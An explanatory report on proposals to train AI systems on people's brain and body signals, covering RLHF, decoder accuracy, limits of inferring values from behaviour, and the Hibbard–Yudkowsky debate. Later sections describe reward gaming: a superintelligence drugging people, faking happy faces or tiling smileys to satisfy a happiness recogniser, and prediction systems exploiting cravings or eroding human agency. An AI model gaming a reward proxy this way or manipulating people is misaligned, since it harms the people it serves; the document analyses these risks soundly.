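# Training AI on a person's internal states instead of their behaviour

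## How a person's inner state can become a reward

Training an AI system on a person's internal states means having it learn from signs such as brain activity, sweating or a change of expression. An internal state is a condition of the person's mind or brain, such as pleasure, desire, approval, surprise or an intention. Developers normally train AI systems on behaviour, meaning what people write, choose, rate or demonstrate. Some researchers have proposed or tried training on internal states instead, which a 2023 proposal called "reinforcement learning from internal states". The method uses only the person's states and doesn't depend on whether the AI system has any of its own.

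### Reward, policy and human feedback

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to make a number, the reward, as large as possible over time. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a thermostat that receives a reward of +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and nothing otherwise. At first it switches the heater on and off at random. Over many rounds it learns to switch the heater on when the room is cold and off when the room is warm. The designer supplies only the reward, not this rule, so anything the reward leaves out, such as the fuel bill, does not affect what the thermostat learns.

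Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements to train AI on qualities that a program cannot easily score, such as clarity or tact. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's choices. In the last step, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores each one, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the usual way of fitting the scores, in which a larger difference between two answers' scores means a higher predicted probability that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring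 answer's chance to about 73%.

The objective of the last step fits on one line:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy and r(x, y) the reward model's score, which training increases on average. The second term measures how far the policy has moved from π_ref, the model it started as, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalised. The penalty is there because the score only approximates what people want, and a policy trained too hard to raise it ends up giving answers that score well but serve people badly.

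Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same objective but doesn't use a separate reward model. Developers train the language model on the pairs themselves, so that the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Both techniques are now only part of the training that follows a language model's initial training on text. Developers also reward answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems.

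A signal from inside a person can therefore either supply the reward r directly or supply the label that marks which of two answers is better. The rest of the training procedure stays the same.

### From the person to the policy and back

Suppose a writing assistant rewrites a user's paragraph, and its developers want it to learn from the user's satisfaction without asking for a rating. Turning that satisfaction into a reward takes five steps.

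1. The internal state: the user reads the new version and is pleased with it.
2. The recorded signal: a headband picks up small voltages at the user's scalp during the next second or two.
3. The decoder, a model that takes a recorded signal and estimates the internal state behind it: here it puts the probability that the user is satisfied at 70%.
4. The reward: a rule that the developers chose turns the estimate into a number, perhaps +1 for anything above 50% and −1 for anything below.
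5. The policy: the training algorithm makes rewrites of this kind more likely.

The changed policy then produces the next rewrite, the user reacts to it, and the process repeats. Engineers call this a closed loop because the measured response determines what the person is shown next, which affects their next response.

Something can go wrong at every step. The user may be pleased about a message that has just arrived on their phone. The headband may pick up a clenched jaw. The conversion rule in the example gives a 51% estimate and a 99% estimate the same reward, which discards all information about strength. Someone also has to train the decoder on recordings for which the right answer is already known. For satisfaction, this usually means asking users how satisfied they are while the sensors run, or showing them passages that ought to please or annoy them. The method therefore still depends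 on behaviour and assumptions about behaviour, which it was supposed to avoid.

In *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, Poole and Lee (2021) describe the same sequence for brain signals. They point out that any classifier makes mistakes, so the feedback to the learning system is always noisy. Most of the systems in their review use the error-related potential, an electrical response that occurs after a person notices a mistake. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) presents NEURO-LOOP, a framework that uses optical recordings of the brain to guide an agent's training while the person only watches. This is a passive brain-computer interface, which reads naturally occurring brain activity without the person trying to control anything.

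Ordinary RLHF mostly lacks the loop from the policy back to the person. As Lambert explains, the standard set-up draws prompts from a fixed collection, the model's answer doesn't affect the next prompt, and the exercise ends after one answer, so the model gets no credit for anything that happens to the person later. If the writing assistant instead learns from rewards added up over a month of sessions with one user, the user becomes part of the environment that the policy acts on. A change in the user that raises next week's readings then counts as success, just as a better paragraph does. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much those later rewards count relative to immediate ones.

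### Four kinds of evidence about a person

The developers of the writing assistant could learn about the user in four ways. They could look at the user's choices, such as whether the user keeps the rewrite or undoes it. They could ask for ratings, such as four stars out of five. They could ask how the user feels, and get answers like "relieved" or "slightly insulted". Or they could record signals from the user's brain or body.

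A choice depends on the alternatives and the circumstances as well as on the person's wishes. A user with a deadline in ten minutes, for example, will keep a rewrite that he or she dislikes. A rating judges the text, while a report of feeling describes the person and so is closer to the subject here. Reports are still a borderline case, because developers learn about the feeling only through what the person says. The user has to notice the feeling, find a word for it and be willing to share it. Reports also matter because so many decoders are trained on them. Recorded signals are the core of the subject, and choices and ratings are included mainly for comparison.

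Researchers differ on how to classify facial expression. Poole and Lee separate explicit feedback (pressing a button), implicit feedback (facial expression, body language, tone of voice) and intrinsic feedback (brain signals, heart rate, blood pressure). *Picking Your Brains*, a review of brain and body measurement in marketing research, groups facial expression with heart rate and sweating as physiological measures. Both classifications are defensible, because people can smile on purpose and often smile without meaning to. This report covers face-reading software when its makers treat the face as a sign of what the person feels.

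In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso (2026) uses a simple notation to argue for using recorded signals. Let B(t) be a person's brain activity over time and A(t) the actions that others can observe. All voluntary actions originate in the brain, so A(t) is a partial projection of B(t). Instruments capture an approximation of the brain activity, B\*(t). Donoso, who works at a neurotechnology company, hypothesises that B\*(t) contains useful information that never appears in A(t). How much of this information it contains depends heavily on the instrument.

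### What the instruments record

Six methods account for most of the work. The prices below are rough figures from *Picking Your Brains*.

| Method | What it records | Speed | Equipment price | Inconvenience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG (electroencephalography) | Voltages at the scalp from the activity of neurons | Milliseconds | About €35,000; wearable sets from €500 | Laboratory caps usually need gel and 30 to 60 minutes of preparation; wearable sets are quicker to fit but pick up muscle movement |
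| fMRI (functional magnetic resonance imaging) | Blood oxygen throughout the brain | One image every 1–2 seconds, of a response that takes about 5 seconds to peak | €1 million or more | The person lies still in a narrow, noisy tube |
| fNIRS (functional near-infrared spectroscopy) | Blood oxygen near the brain's surface, by means of light through the skull | A few seconds | €10,000 to €200,000 | Portable and silent, but a session takes about an hour |
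| Eye tracking | Where and how long a person looks; pupil size | Fast enough to follow the eye's quick jumps | €100 to €30,000 | Slight; glasses and contact lenses can interfere |
| Skin conductance | Activity of the sweat glands | A few seconds | €100 to €2,000 | Slight; electrodes on the hand or wrist |
| Facial coding | Movements of facial muscles on video | As fast as the camera | About €10,000 | Nothing to wear, but the camera needs a clear view |

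EEG is fast because it measures electrical activity directly. But the skull and scalp blur the signal, and *Statistical Opportunities in Neuroimaging* (Kang, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) lists poor spatial detail as EEG's main limitation. fMRI and fNIRS are slower because they measure how the blood supply responds to the neurons. Of the three, only fMRI gives a good view of structures deep in the brain, including some involved in emotional responses. The light that fNIRS uses does not reach that deep.

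*Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity* (2025) compared EEG with fMRI by training decoders to recover features of a picture from the brain activity of someone looking at it. Decoding worked best 110 milliseconds after the picture appeared with EEG, and roughly five seconds after with fMRI. The paper estimated that an hour of recording costs $263 with EEG and $935 to $1,093 with fMRI, depending on the strength of the magnet. To reach a very weak correlation of 0.01 between decoded and true features, a decoder needed about 5,000 picture presentations with EEG and 57 with the strongest fMRI scanner. EEG makes up for much of this difference because the pictures can be shown much faster. For the same recording time, one of the EEG data sets did about as well as one from a weaker fMRI scanner, but the strongest scanner still did better.

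Averaging over repeated viewings of the same picture improved the results for every device. This would be hard to do with a writing assistant, because its user can read a new paragraph for the first time only once. Pictures are also a favourable case because the experimenters know exactly what the person saw, while nobody can know as certainly how satisfied a reader was.

The bodily measures are cheaper and more practical for everyday use, but harder to interpret. Skin conductance rises with arousal, typically within seconds. The study *Emotion, attention and stress regulation as markers of resilience*, for example, looked for responses one to four seconds after a startling stimulus. Both pleasant and unpleasant arousal raise skin conductance, so a delighted user and a furious one may produce the same trace. Heat also affects it. *Wearable Sensing for Personal Thermal Comfort in the Built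 Environment* reviews 30 studies that used the signal to track how people respond to temperature. The review also notes that electrodes on the fingers generally give a better signal than a wristband but get in the way more.

Facial coding software first infers which small muscle movements a face is making, then infers an emotion from their combination. *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection of emotion–behavior relationships* gives the example of sadness, in which the inner brows rise, the brow lowers and the corners of the mouth drop. A user who lowers the brow while concentrating on a difficult sentence is therefore making one of the movements associated with sadness. The standard catalogue has 46 such movements, and version 8 of FaceReader, a widely used program, detects 20 of them.

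### How to tell whether a decoder works

Papers in this field usually report a decoder's accuracy as a plain percentage, which can mislead. Suppose the user of the writing assistant is satisfied with 90 rewrites out of 100. A useless decoder that always outputs "satisfied" is right 90% of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the decoder's accuracy on the satisfied cases and its accuracy on the dissatisfied ones, as *Robust Single Trial Identification of Conscious Percepts Triggered by Sensory Events* explains. The useless decoder scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

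A more informative decoder might correctly identify 70% of the satisfied cases and 60% of the dissatisfied ones. Its balanced accuracy would be 65%, and its plain accuracy would be 69%, far below the useless decoder's plain accuracy.

The chance level is the score that guessing would earn, which is 50% for two classes of equal size and 20% for five. These figures are exact only for infinite data. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* cites a demonstration that a two-class decoder can reach 70% on small data sets even when the labels carry no information. Researchers therefore calculate how high a score must be before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. With 200 trials and two classes, the threshold is 56% at the usual 5% significance level and 61% at the 0.1% level, according to *Machine learning classification of active viewing of pain and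 non-pain images*.

A decoder can beat chance and still give many wrong rewards. The 65% decoder, applied to the same 100 rewrites, gives a negative reward 33 times, but only six of those rewrites displeased the user. The assistant can still learn if the rewards are right on average. With rewards of +1 and −1, rewrites that please the user receive 0.4 on average and rewrites that displease the user receive −0.2. Poole and Lee report that systems with rather poor classifiers often learned. But averaging only helps when the errors are random. If the decoder tends to classify any short paragraph as satisfying, more data will not cancel the mistake, and the assistant will learn to write short paragraphs.

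## What behaviour leaves open and what inner data can add

Developers can collect records of behaviour cheaply and in huge quantities, so brain and body signals are worth collecting only if they add information that behaviour does not provide. Behaviour does not show how far people's actions reflect their values and how far they reflect mistakes. Someone who eats a sweet may have wanted it or may have given in to temptation, and a record of the behaviour would look the same in both cases.

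### Working backwards from behaviour to values

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent values from how it behaves. It starts with a person's policy, or a sample of it, and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give reasons to infer a reward function rather than simply copy the person. Knowing the reward helps a system outperform the person and cope with new environments, and a reward function is usually much shorter to describe than a policy. For example, a system that has learned that a driver wants to arrive quickly and safely can use this in a city the driver has never visited.

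Working backwards requires an assumption about how people turn values into actions. The usual one is noisy rationality, which means that people tend to choose the better option, and do so more reliably the more the options differ. In symbols, the probability of choosing option a grows with the exponential of its value R(a):

$$P(a)\;\propto\;e^{R(a)}$$

RLHF reward models usually rely on the same rule.

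Suppose a colleague offers someone a sweet after lunch on ten days, and the person takes it on eight, so the odds of taking it are 4 to 1. Under noisy rationality, taking the sweet must be worth about 1.39 points more than declining it, because e to the power 1.39 is about 4. An AI assistant that orders this person's groceries would conclude that the person values sweets and buy some.

Noise here means random slips, which even out over many choices. But human errors often run in one direction, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that repeated errors distort the inference. If a person regrets every sweet they eat, each sweet is still counted as evidence that they like them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. RLHF algorithms have to assume a model of how people form preferences, and a bad model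 can give a poor estimate of what they want. As a remedy, they studied whether designers can influence people to express preferences in the form that the algorithm assumes.

### One behaviour, many sets of values

Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer can learn without assuming anything about how rational the person is. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The reward function R gives the value of each action in each situation. The planner p is the procedure that turns those values into behaviour, and it includes all of the person's good sense, bias, haste and forgetfulness. Together they produce the policy:

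$$p(R)=\pi$$

The observer sees only π and wants to know R. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. No behaviour can therefore rule out any set of values. The person who takes eight sweets out of ten fits all of these descriptions, among countless others:

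| What the person values | How the person chooses | Odds of taking the sweet | What the grocery assistant should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweets | A little noisily | 4 to 1 | Buy sweets |
| Restraint | A little noisily, but with a strong impulse to take sweets | Values alone give 1 to 4; the impulse multiplies this by 16, making 4 to 1 | Leave them out |
| Restraint | By leaning towards the less valued option | Values would give 1 to 4; the planner reverses this to 4 to 1 | Leave them out |
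| Neither | From habit | 4 to 1 | Either |

Watching more lunches would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem holds even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Inverse reinforcement learning has two older ambiguities that are less serious. The first is that doubling all the values leaves the best behaviour unchanged, which is harmless because the options keep the same ranking. The second is that several goals may explain a perfectly rational person's behaviour in one environment, but the observer can narrow them down by watching the person in others.

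In daily life people rarely notice the difficulty. If the person locks the sweets in a drawer and gives a colleague the key, most onlookers will conclude that he or she values restraint, because they assume that calm plans reflect a person's values better than choices made with a sweet in view. But the locked drawer fits equally well with someone who values sweets and has occasional bouts of self-denial. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as a mistake and cannot come from observation alone. People share enough of them to understand one another, but designers would have to build some into an AI system.

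Without such assumptions, the possible losses are large. Armstrong and Mindermann measure them as regret, the value a policy loses compared with the best available policy. Using an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, they show that whatever policy a machine follows, some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour gives that policy at least half of the greatest possible regret.

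### Why the simplest explanation can be wrong

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this rule would pick out the right values. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of something.

Some absurd explanations are among the shortest. In one, the person values nothing and the planner is just a list of what the person does. In another, the person values exactly what he or she is doing at every moment, and so never makes a mistake. These are short because any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and each of them adds only a few lines of code to the policy itself.

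A psychologist would require a fuller explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person's values and biases would have to state how strong this effect is and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

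A preference for simplicity also does not determine whether something is good or bad for the person. If we reverse every value in the correct explanation and replace the planner with one that pursues the opposite of the values it is given, the behaviour stays the same and the program grows by little more than two minus signs. An assistant that looks for the simplest explanation therefore has no good reason to prefer "loves sweets" to "hates sweets".

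These proofs assume a reasonable programming language, because somebody could always design one in which the correct explanation is a single character. The claim that the correct explanation is longer than the absurd ones is only a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with qualitative arguments. For example, philosophers and economists have long failed to find a simple rule for separating values from errors. The reversal of values does not depend on this conjecture and is damaging by itself. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem.

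An assistant needs to distinguish what a person values from what merely drives them, and a model that predicts behaviour well need not learn that distinction. It might well learn something similar to "preference" and "mistake", since such ideas can make people easier to predict, but the division most useful for prediction need not be the one an assistant requires.

### What a brain reading adds

Armstrong and Mindermann also considered looking at a person's internal states, using a poker game as an example. Alice has a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but her opponent Bob has been betting as if he holds that pair. Alice stays in the game. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that she will probably lose. She would act the same way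 in both cases, even though the two aims are exact opposites in this hand.

If Alice were a computer program, a reader of her code could tell whether she calculates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in if it is above 50%, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and stays in if it is below 50%. This works only if variables with names like "cards" and "chance of winning" really stand for those things. A human brain has no names attached to its parts, so an observer has to establish what each part stands for.

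The same applies to sweets. Suppose a scanner records two signals whenever the colleague is offered a sweet, and experimenters have established that both influence the choice. Signal X multiplies the odds of taking the sweet by 16 and signal Y divides them by 4, which together give the observed odds of 4 to 1. The recording shows two opposing influences, which the observer could not have learned from behaviour. This counts against a simple habit, and against a mild liking with nothing opposing it.

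The observer still doesn't know which force the assistant should follow. If Y is the person's considered wish and X is a craving, the assistant shouldn't buy sweets. If X is the value the person places on sweets and Y is a fear of what colleagues will think, it should buy them. The recording is the same in both cases. Earlier experiments might help, for example if they found that X also rose in people who reported enjoying their food. But then labelling X as value depends on those reports and on a decision to treat enjoyment as value.

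Armstrong and Mindermann's one-line proof extends to brain recordings, because a recording can be treated as another thing the person produces, alongside actions. Any set of values still fits the data, since there is a planner that produces the same actions and recordings as the person whatever reward function it receives.

Inner data can still settle whether something is a preference or a bias once someone has chosen a rule for interpreting the data. *Anchoring vs Taste* models a chocolate buyer who responds to two things: whether the chocolate contains nuts, and whether someone in a film paid £0.01 or £100 for chocolate. Under the essay's rule, a factor is probably a preference if it passes through a particular internal channel, and a bias if it affects the buyer's valuation by another route. The taste for nuts then counts as a preference and the film's influence as a bias. A second buyer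 behaves identically but has different internal wiring, so the rule reverses the two labels. The inner data doesn't supply the rule itself. *Toy model of preference bias and extra information*, which is also about buying chocolate, notes that its own interpretation relies on knowing that "sour" is a negative word. Such assumptions are true of people, but an AI system does not acquire them just by observing people.

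### Wanting, liking and approving

So far "value" has stood for one thing inside the person. Research on motivation suggests that there are several, and that they can conflict.

The best-known evidence concerns dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. In the 1980s the dominant theory was that dopamine produces pleasure. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe the experiments that led them to reject it. Researchers destroyed 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the parts of rats' brains that drive motivation. The rats never again ate, drank or pursued any reward of their own accord. But they still showed the normal signs of enjoyment, such as licking their lips, when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system instead, rats pursued and ate more food but showed no more signs of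 enjoyment than before.

Robinson and Berridge therefore distinguish "wanting", the pull of a reward or a reminder of it, from "liking", the pleasure of having it. Evidence from humans supports this distinction. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, gave normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when apathetic towards them. In another study, cocaine users could press one button for a very small dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and delivered only salt water, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

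This history shows why it matters to label an inner signal correctly. Engineers who built a reward from a dopamine-related signal in 1985 would have thought they were rewarding pleasure. On Robinson and Berridge's account, the same recordings would have led them to reward craving. Robinson and Berridge add that some prominent addiction researchers still write as though dopamine causes pleasure.

Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, also separates "wanting" from ordinary desire. A person trying to give up sugar may consciously want to refuse a sweet while the sight of it creates a strong pull to eat it. Usually the pull adds urgency to what the person consciously wants, but in addiction it can be toward something they don't consciously want.

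Asking people does not always reveal the pull. In one experiment that Berridge describes, researchers showed thirsty participants happy or angry faces too briefly for them to notice. After happy faces, participants poured and drank more of a fruit drink and offered a higher price for it than after neutral faces. After angry faces, they poured and drank less and offered a lower price. Their ratings of their own mood did not change.

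Not everyone accepts that wanting and liking are so separate. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* sets out Rolls's theory that a single specification of a goal produces both the effort to reach it and the emotion on reaching it. This is efficient for evolution, because genes need to specify each goal only once. The paper calls the split between wanting and liking "apparent", and describes wanting as a conditioned tendency to approach rewards. The theory explains well why wanting and liking usually go together. But even in this theory the conditioned tendency contributes to addiction, so a training reward based on it could still favour things that harm people.

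Economists and psychologists similarly distinguish two kinds of utility, a term for how good an outcome is for someone. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices. Experienced utility is the pleasure or pain of living through it, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman revived as a concept from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. *Measuring happiness under interpersonal comparison* gives the example of smokers, who may decide to have a cigarette although they would be better off without it. *Opposite environmental gating of the experienced utility ('liking') and decision utility ('wanting')*, a paper on heroin and cocaine, matches the two kinds of utility to Berridge's terms. The match is loose for decision utility, because it covers everything that affects a decision, including conscious plans, while Berridge's "wanting" is only one of those influences.

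A brain-trained AI system could be built to maximise experienced utility, but *Measuring happiness under interpersonal comparison* stresses that treating experienced utility as the measure of what is good requires a separate value judgement. Experienced utility is also hard to add up, because people feel pleasure and pain when they remember an experience. *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory* quotes Kahneman's view that these "must surely be counted" too. A scan taken while someone eats a sweet would miss any mild regret they feel later that afternoon.

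People also have views about their own desires and pleasures. Considered endorsement is what a person would approve of after thinking it over with the relevant facts. *What are biases anyway* quotes a demanding version from the paper "Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron", which defines preferences as the choices people would make with complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and "no lack of self-control". Nobody has ever met those conditions, so no instrument can record the choices, and a brain reading could at most be evidence of what they would be.

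Weaker versions, such as what the person would say after a day's thought, are easier to observe but less stable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments by the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds when the experimenters argued for one answer. The order of survey questions can also change how people describe their values.

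The person at lunch may therefore feel a strong urge to eat the sweet, enjoy it only a little, and on reflection wish they had declined it. With a perfect decoder for each state, the grocery assistant would get three accurate but conflicting readings.

### The 2023 proposal for learning from internal states

The phrase "reinforcement learning from internal states" comes from Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), who suggest it as the last of four research topics in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*. They mainly argue that an AI system that does what people intend is still unsafe, because it can change what people intend. They want AI systems to protect human agency, meaning people's control over their lives and future, as a goal in its own right. They also simulate an adviser whose small nudges leave a person with fewer options.

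The proposal would amend inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from behaviour alone. A system would instead observe both the person's behaviour and neural states, and infer the reward function from the processes that generate the behaviour. Mitelut and colleagues want to find out how powerful algorithms for predicting behaviour could become, and what risks they would create. They also want to test whether internal states lead to a better understanding of people's goals and rewards.

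The whole proposal takes up three short paragraphs and contains no algorithm or experiment. Mitelut and colleagues describe a system that uses neural states as evidence about the person's values and works out the reward from this evidence and from behaviour. The name "Reinforcement learning from internal states" is slightly misleading because it suggests a more direct method, in which the system receives a reward whenever the person is in a good state.

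The interest in prediction comes from earlier neuroscience. Mitelut and colleagues cite fMRI studies in which simple classifiers predicted, better than chance and several seconds ahead, whether people would press a left or right button, or add or subtract two numbers. Another study did the same for whether people would find a picture pleasing. These experiments used coarse signals, and instruments are improving. The number of single neurons that researchers could record at once doubled about every 7.4 years between the 1950s and the 2010s. More recent work has recorded a million neurons at once, though not in people. Mitelut and colleagues extrapolate that by 2050 researchers may be able to record between 0.1% and 1% of the roughly 16 billion neurons in the human cortex.

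They suggest that an AI system might pre-empt human agency once it predicts future choices with more than, for example, 30% accuracy. Like a decoder's plain accuracy, that figure means little by itself, because someone who always predicts that the person at lunch will take the sweet is right 80% of the time. A better test would measure how much the neural data improve a prediction based on past behaviour.

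*Agency engineering*, an essay on the same subject, argues that prediction is worrying because people are quite predictable given data on their behaviour and internal states, and both hostile and well-meaning systems will put pressure on the causes of their choices. On the essay's reading, Thomas Aquinas thought people could be free even if God knows what they will do, mostly because God was not interested in interfering, but the operators of a prediction system may well be interested in doing so.

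### What a minimal formal version would need

A workable version of the proposal would need a model that links values, internal states, actions and recordings. Let s be the situation, a the action, z the recording, and u the internal states at work, such as a craving and a considered wish. R and p are again the reward function and the planner, and m is a measurement model, which describes what the instrument picks up when the person is in a given state. One simple form is:

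$$P(a,z\mid s)=\sum_{u}P(u\mid s;R,p)\;P(a\mid u,s;p)\;P(z\mid u;m)$$

The first factor is the probability that a situation produces certain internal states in someone with these values and this way of deciding. The second is the probability that those states lead to the action, and the third is the probability that those states produce the recording. Summing over u covers all the internal states the person might have been in. A learning algorithm would search for the R, p and m that make the observed actions and recordings most probable. Without z and the third factor, this is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with hidden states between the situation and the action.

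Researchers would then have to supply at least four things:

- A limited family of reward functions and planners. For the sweets, this could be one number for the value of taking a sweet and another for the strength of the impulse.
- Separate recordings for fitting the measurement model, made while the experimenters have independent evidence of the person's state.
- A normative assumption about which part of u represents value. Without it, someone could exchange the labels "value" and "craving" throughout the model and get exactly the same fit.
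- A comparison with the same model trained on behaviour alone, and a standard for deciding which of the two describes the person's values better.

The last item is harder than it looks, because a model can predict every choice correctly and still be wrong about the person's values, as all four descriptions of the person at lunch show. Researchers might ask people a week later what they would have wanted the assistant to do, and check which model comes closer to their answers. This is a reasonable experiment, but it treats people's later statements as the truth, and those statements are themselves behaviour.

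Researchers could measure the danger much more easily, by comparing how well the two models predict the next choice and how many seconds ahead. Neither making this comparison nor exploiting the predictions requires deciding which signal is value. A seller can use a prediction of when a craving will be strongest without knowing whether the customer approves of it. A research programme of this kind could therefore succeed at prediction, with all its risks, and still fail to improve models of human values.

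### Whether the extra information is about values

Donoso's argument for recording the brain seems to offer a way to learn what behaviour leaves open. If actions A are only a projection of brain activity, different brain states can lead to the same action, just as different objects can cast the same shadow. Recordings B\* might then reveal differences that can't be seen in actions.

Learning people's values requires something more specific. If V stands for what a person values, the condition is:

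$$I(V;B^*\mid A)>0$$

In words, an observer who already knew everything the person does would still learn something about their values from the recording. This does not follow from actions being a projection of internal states. A recording might reveal things that behaviour doesn't, such as the red wrapper on the sweet, an itch in the person's foot or the noise of the scanner, without showing whether the person would rather have declined the sweet. It might also miss the relevant activity, especially if that activity is deep in the brain.

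Research on particular brain regions gives Donoso better evidence. Studies have linked the ventral striatum to expected reward, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex to the value of many kinds of goods, and the orbitofrontal cortex to how much people will pay. These findings make it plausible that a good recording contains information about some kinds of value. But the ventral striatum is also involved in novelty-seeking and effort, and signals in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex also vary with confidence and self-control. Donoso suggests recording several regions together to account for these influences. This could make the measure of one state more accurate, but it would not settle which state ought to count.

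Donoso also argues that some of these processes are automatic, needing no intention from the person, and so give a more objective and immediate signal than a rating, which people can adjust or give carelessly. But a person may disown an automatic response. The cocaine users' preference for a button they called worthless was automatic in this sense, and an assistant that learned from it would bring them more cocaine.

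Whether V is in the recording therefore depends on what V means. If it means momentary pleasure or craving, the research gives some reason for optimism. There is less reason to expect a recording to contain considered endorsement, since the person may not have considered the matter yet. Donoso, whose training method would use brain signals alongside ratings, cites a useful test from other researchers: brain data are worth having when they cost less than behavioural data or when behaviour cannot reveal the information. In the lunch example, brain data would not cost less, because the assistant can ask in a few seconds whether to stop buying sweets. The case for recordings is stronger when people cannot report what moves them, as with the thirsty participants whose mood ratings never changed.

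## Proposals to reward happiness, approval and neural value

The proposals to train AI on people's internal states differ most in how much they rely on those states. The oldest, published in 2001, uses people's happiness as the entire reward. An essay from 2021 suggests adding brain recordings to the data for training methods that already use human judgement. In January 2026, Donoso proposed adding a brain signal to the ratings that train language models. Also in 2026, Daniel Furman and colleagues proposed rewarding a language model for its effect on a listener's brain activity.

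| Proposal | Internal state | Signal | Role in training | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbard, 2001 | Happiness | Face, voice, body language | The whole reward | Argument only |
| Essay of 2021 | Approval and other reactions; values | Any brain recording | Extra data to imitate, or a finer approval score | None; suggests small experiments |
| Donoso, 2026 | Value, confidence, negative feeling | fMRI or EEG | A term added to the reward from ratings | Earlier research on other tasks |
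| Furman and colleagues, 2026 | A listener's thoughts and feelings | EEG | One source of a three-part reward | A prototype and a plan for testing it |

None of them came with an experiment that tests the proposed method, so their merits depend on the arguments.

### Happiness as the whole reward

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made the 2001 proposal in an article titled "Super-Intelligent Machines". Hibbard wanted machines to have unconditional love for all humans as their basic emotion. Developers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then put this recogniser into much more capable machines as a fixed part. These more capable machines would receive a positive reward when people are happy and a negative one when they are unhappy.

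RLHF later used a similar two-stage arrangement, but its reward model scores only text. Hibbard's recogniser would score everything a superintelligent machine does to the world, based on how people look and sound afterwards.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, raised two objections on a mailing list in May 2003. Hibbard (2003) quotes both in a reply, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. The first is that a machine could satisfy the recogniser by giving people "euphoride", an imaginary drug that produces happiness. The second is that it could replace people with quintillions of microscopic mannequins that display happiness. Yudkowsky added that the machine would seem to work well while it lacked the power to do this.

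A better decoder could deal with the mannequins, where the recogniser mistakenly detects happiness that nobody feels. It could not deal with the drug, because people who take it really are in the state that the designers chose to reward, and the fault lies in that choice.

Hibbard replied that an intelligent machine uses a model of the world to predict the long-term effects of its actions, rather than only reacting to immediate rewards. Such a model would connect happiness with family, friends, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness, poor health and drug addiction. Hibbard compared this to a baby's love for its mother, which starts with warmth, milk and smiles and grows into something much richer. He added that he loves to hear happiness in his wife's voice, but has never considered giving her drugs or replacing her with a doll and a tape recorder.

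Foresight helps against some drugs. Suppose the recogniser scores each day from 0 to 1. A life with friends and work scores 0.6 every day, while a drug scores 0.9 for ten days and 0.1 after that. A machine that discounts later rewards by less than about 9% a day will choose the friends and work. But if the drug scores 0.9 every day for life, the machine will choose the drug at any discount rate, and a more accurate model of the world will only make that choice more certain. In this design, friends and freedom count only as ways of producing happiness, so the machine drops them if something else produces more. Hibbard's feelings about his wife are a poor comparison because he presumably cares about more than the sound of her voice.

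### Telling a smile from a smiley

The argument resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky used the 2001 proposal as an example of technical failure in a draft book chapter and asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. In an email, *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) argued that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, they will also be able to build a recogniser that is more accurate than any human and won't be fooled by a smiley. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by assuming that a machine could be clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to distinguish a smiley from a human face.

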